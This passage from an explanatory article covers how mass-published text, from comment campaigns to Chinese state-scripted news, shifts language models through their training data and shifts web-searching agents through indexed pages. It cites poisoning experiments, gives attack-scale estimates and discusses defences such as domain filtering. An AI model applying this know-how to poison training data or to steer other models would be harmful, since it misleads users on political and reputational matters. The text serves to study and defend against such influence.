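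Even the smallest share in the table, 0.001%, is a lot of comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so that share is about 520,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. If 4% of comments survived, an attacker would have to post about 250,000. The result doesn't show that 250 comments can change a model's opinion. Commercial models are also much larger and are tuned more extensively, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly they would be affected.

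State media are a more worrying example, because governments can publish far more than any comment campaign. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. It found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, overlapped extensively with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

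To test for a causal effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an older model with 13 billion parameters, on state-scripted news and then gave it standard tuning in English. After only 6,400 articles, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. Here the influence survived tuning, perhaps because the articles were longer than comments, the model had seen little Chinese before, and the tuning was in another language.

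Commercial models behave as we would expect if the same thing had happened to them. They completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from memory, and human raters judged their answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers about governments were also more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each finding could have another explanation, but together the findings are the best evidence that mass publication affects deployed models through training. The researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional, a by-product of propaganda written for people.

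### Why the two routes differ in speed and permanence

A page can influence an agent that searches the web as soon as a search engine indexes it. The BBC reporter's hot dog ranking did so in less than a day. The page doesn't change the model itself, so it stops affecting later searches once the site deletes it or the search engine stops returning it, unless those searches return copies from other sites.

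Influencing a model through its training data takes much longer, because a crawler has to save the page, a developer has to include it in a training set, and users then have to wait for the resulting model. This suits slow campaigns about the reputation of a government or a brand better than a false report about a recent battle, which may be irrelevant by then. Once a model has been trained on the text, deleting the original page has no effect on the model. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts without damaging the model, and Graf and colleagues warn that a remedy may require retraining from scratch.

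The best time to intervene is therefore before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and took extra care with Russian-language text. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the articles they appear under, and being more suspicious of text added to an old page between two crawls. Filtering out known domains solves only part of the problem. Just 12% of the documents in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-media text came from a known government or news site.
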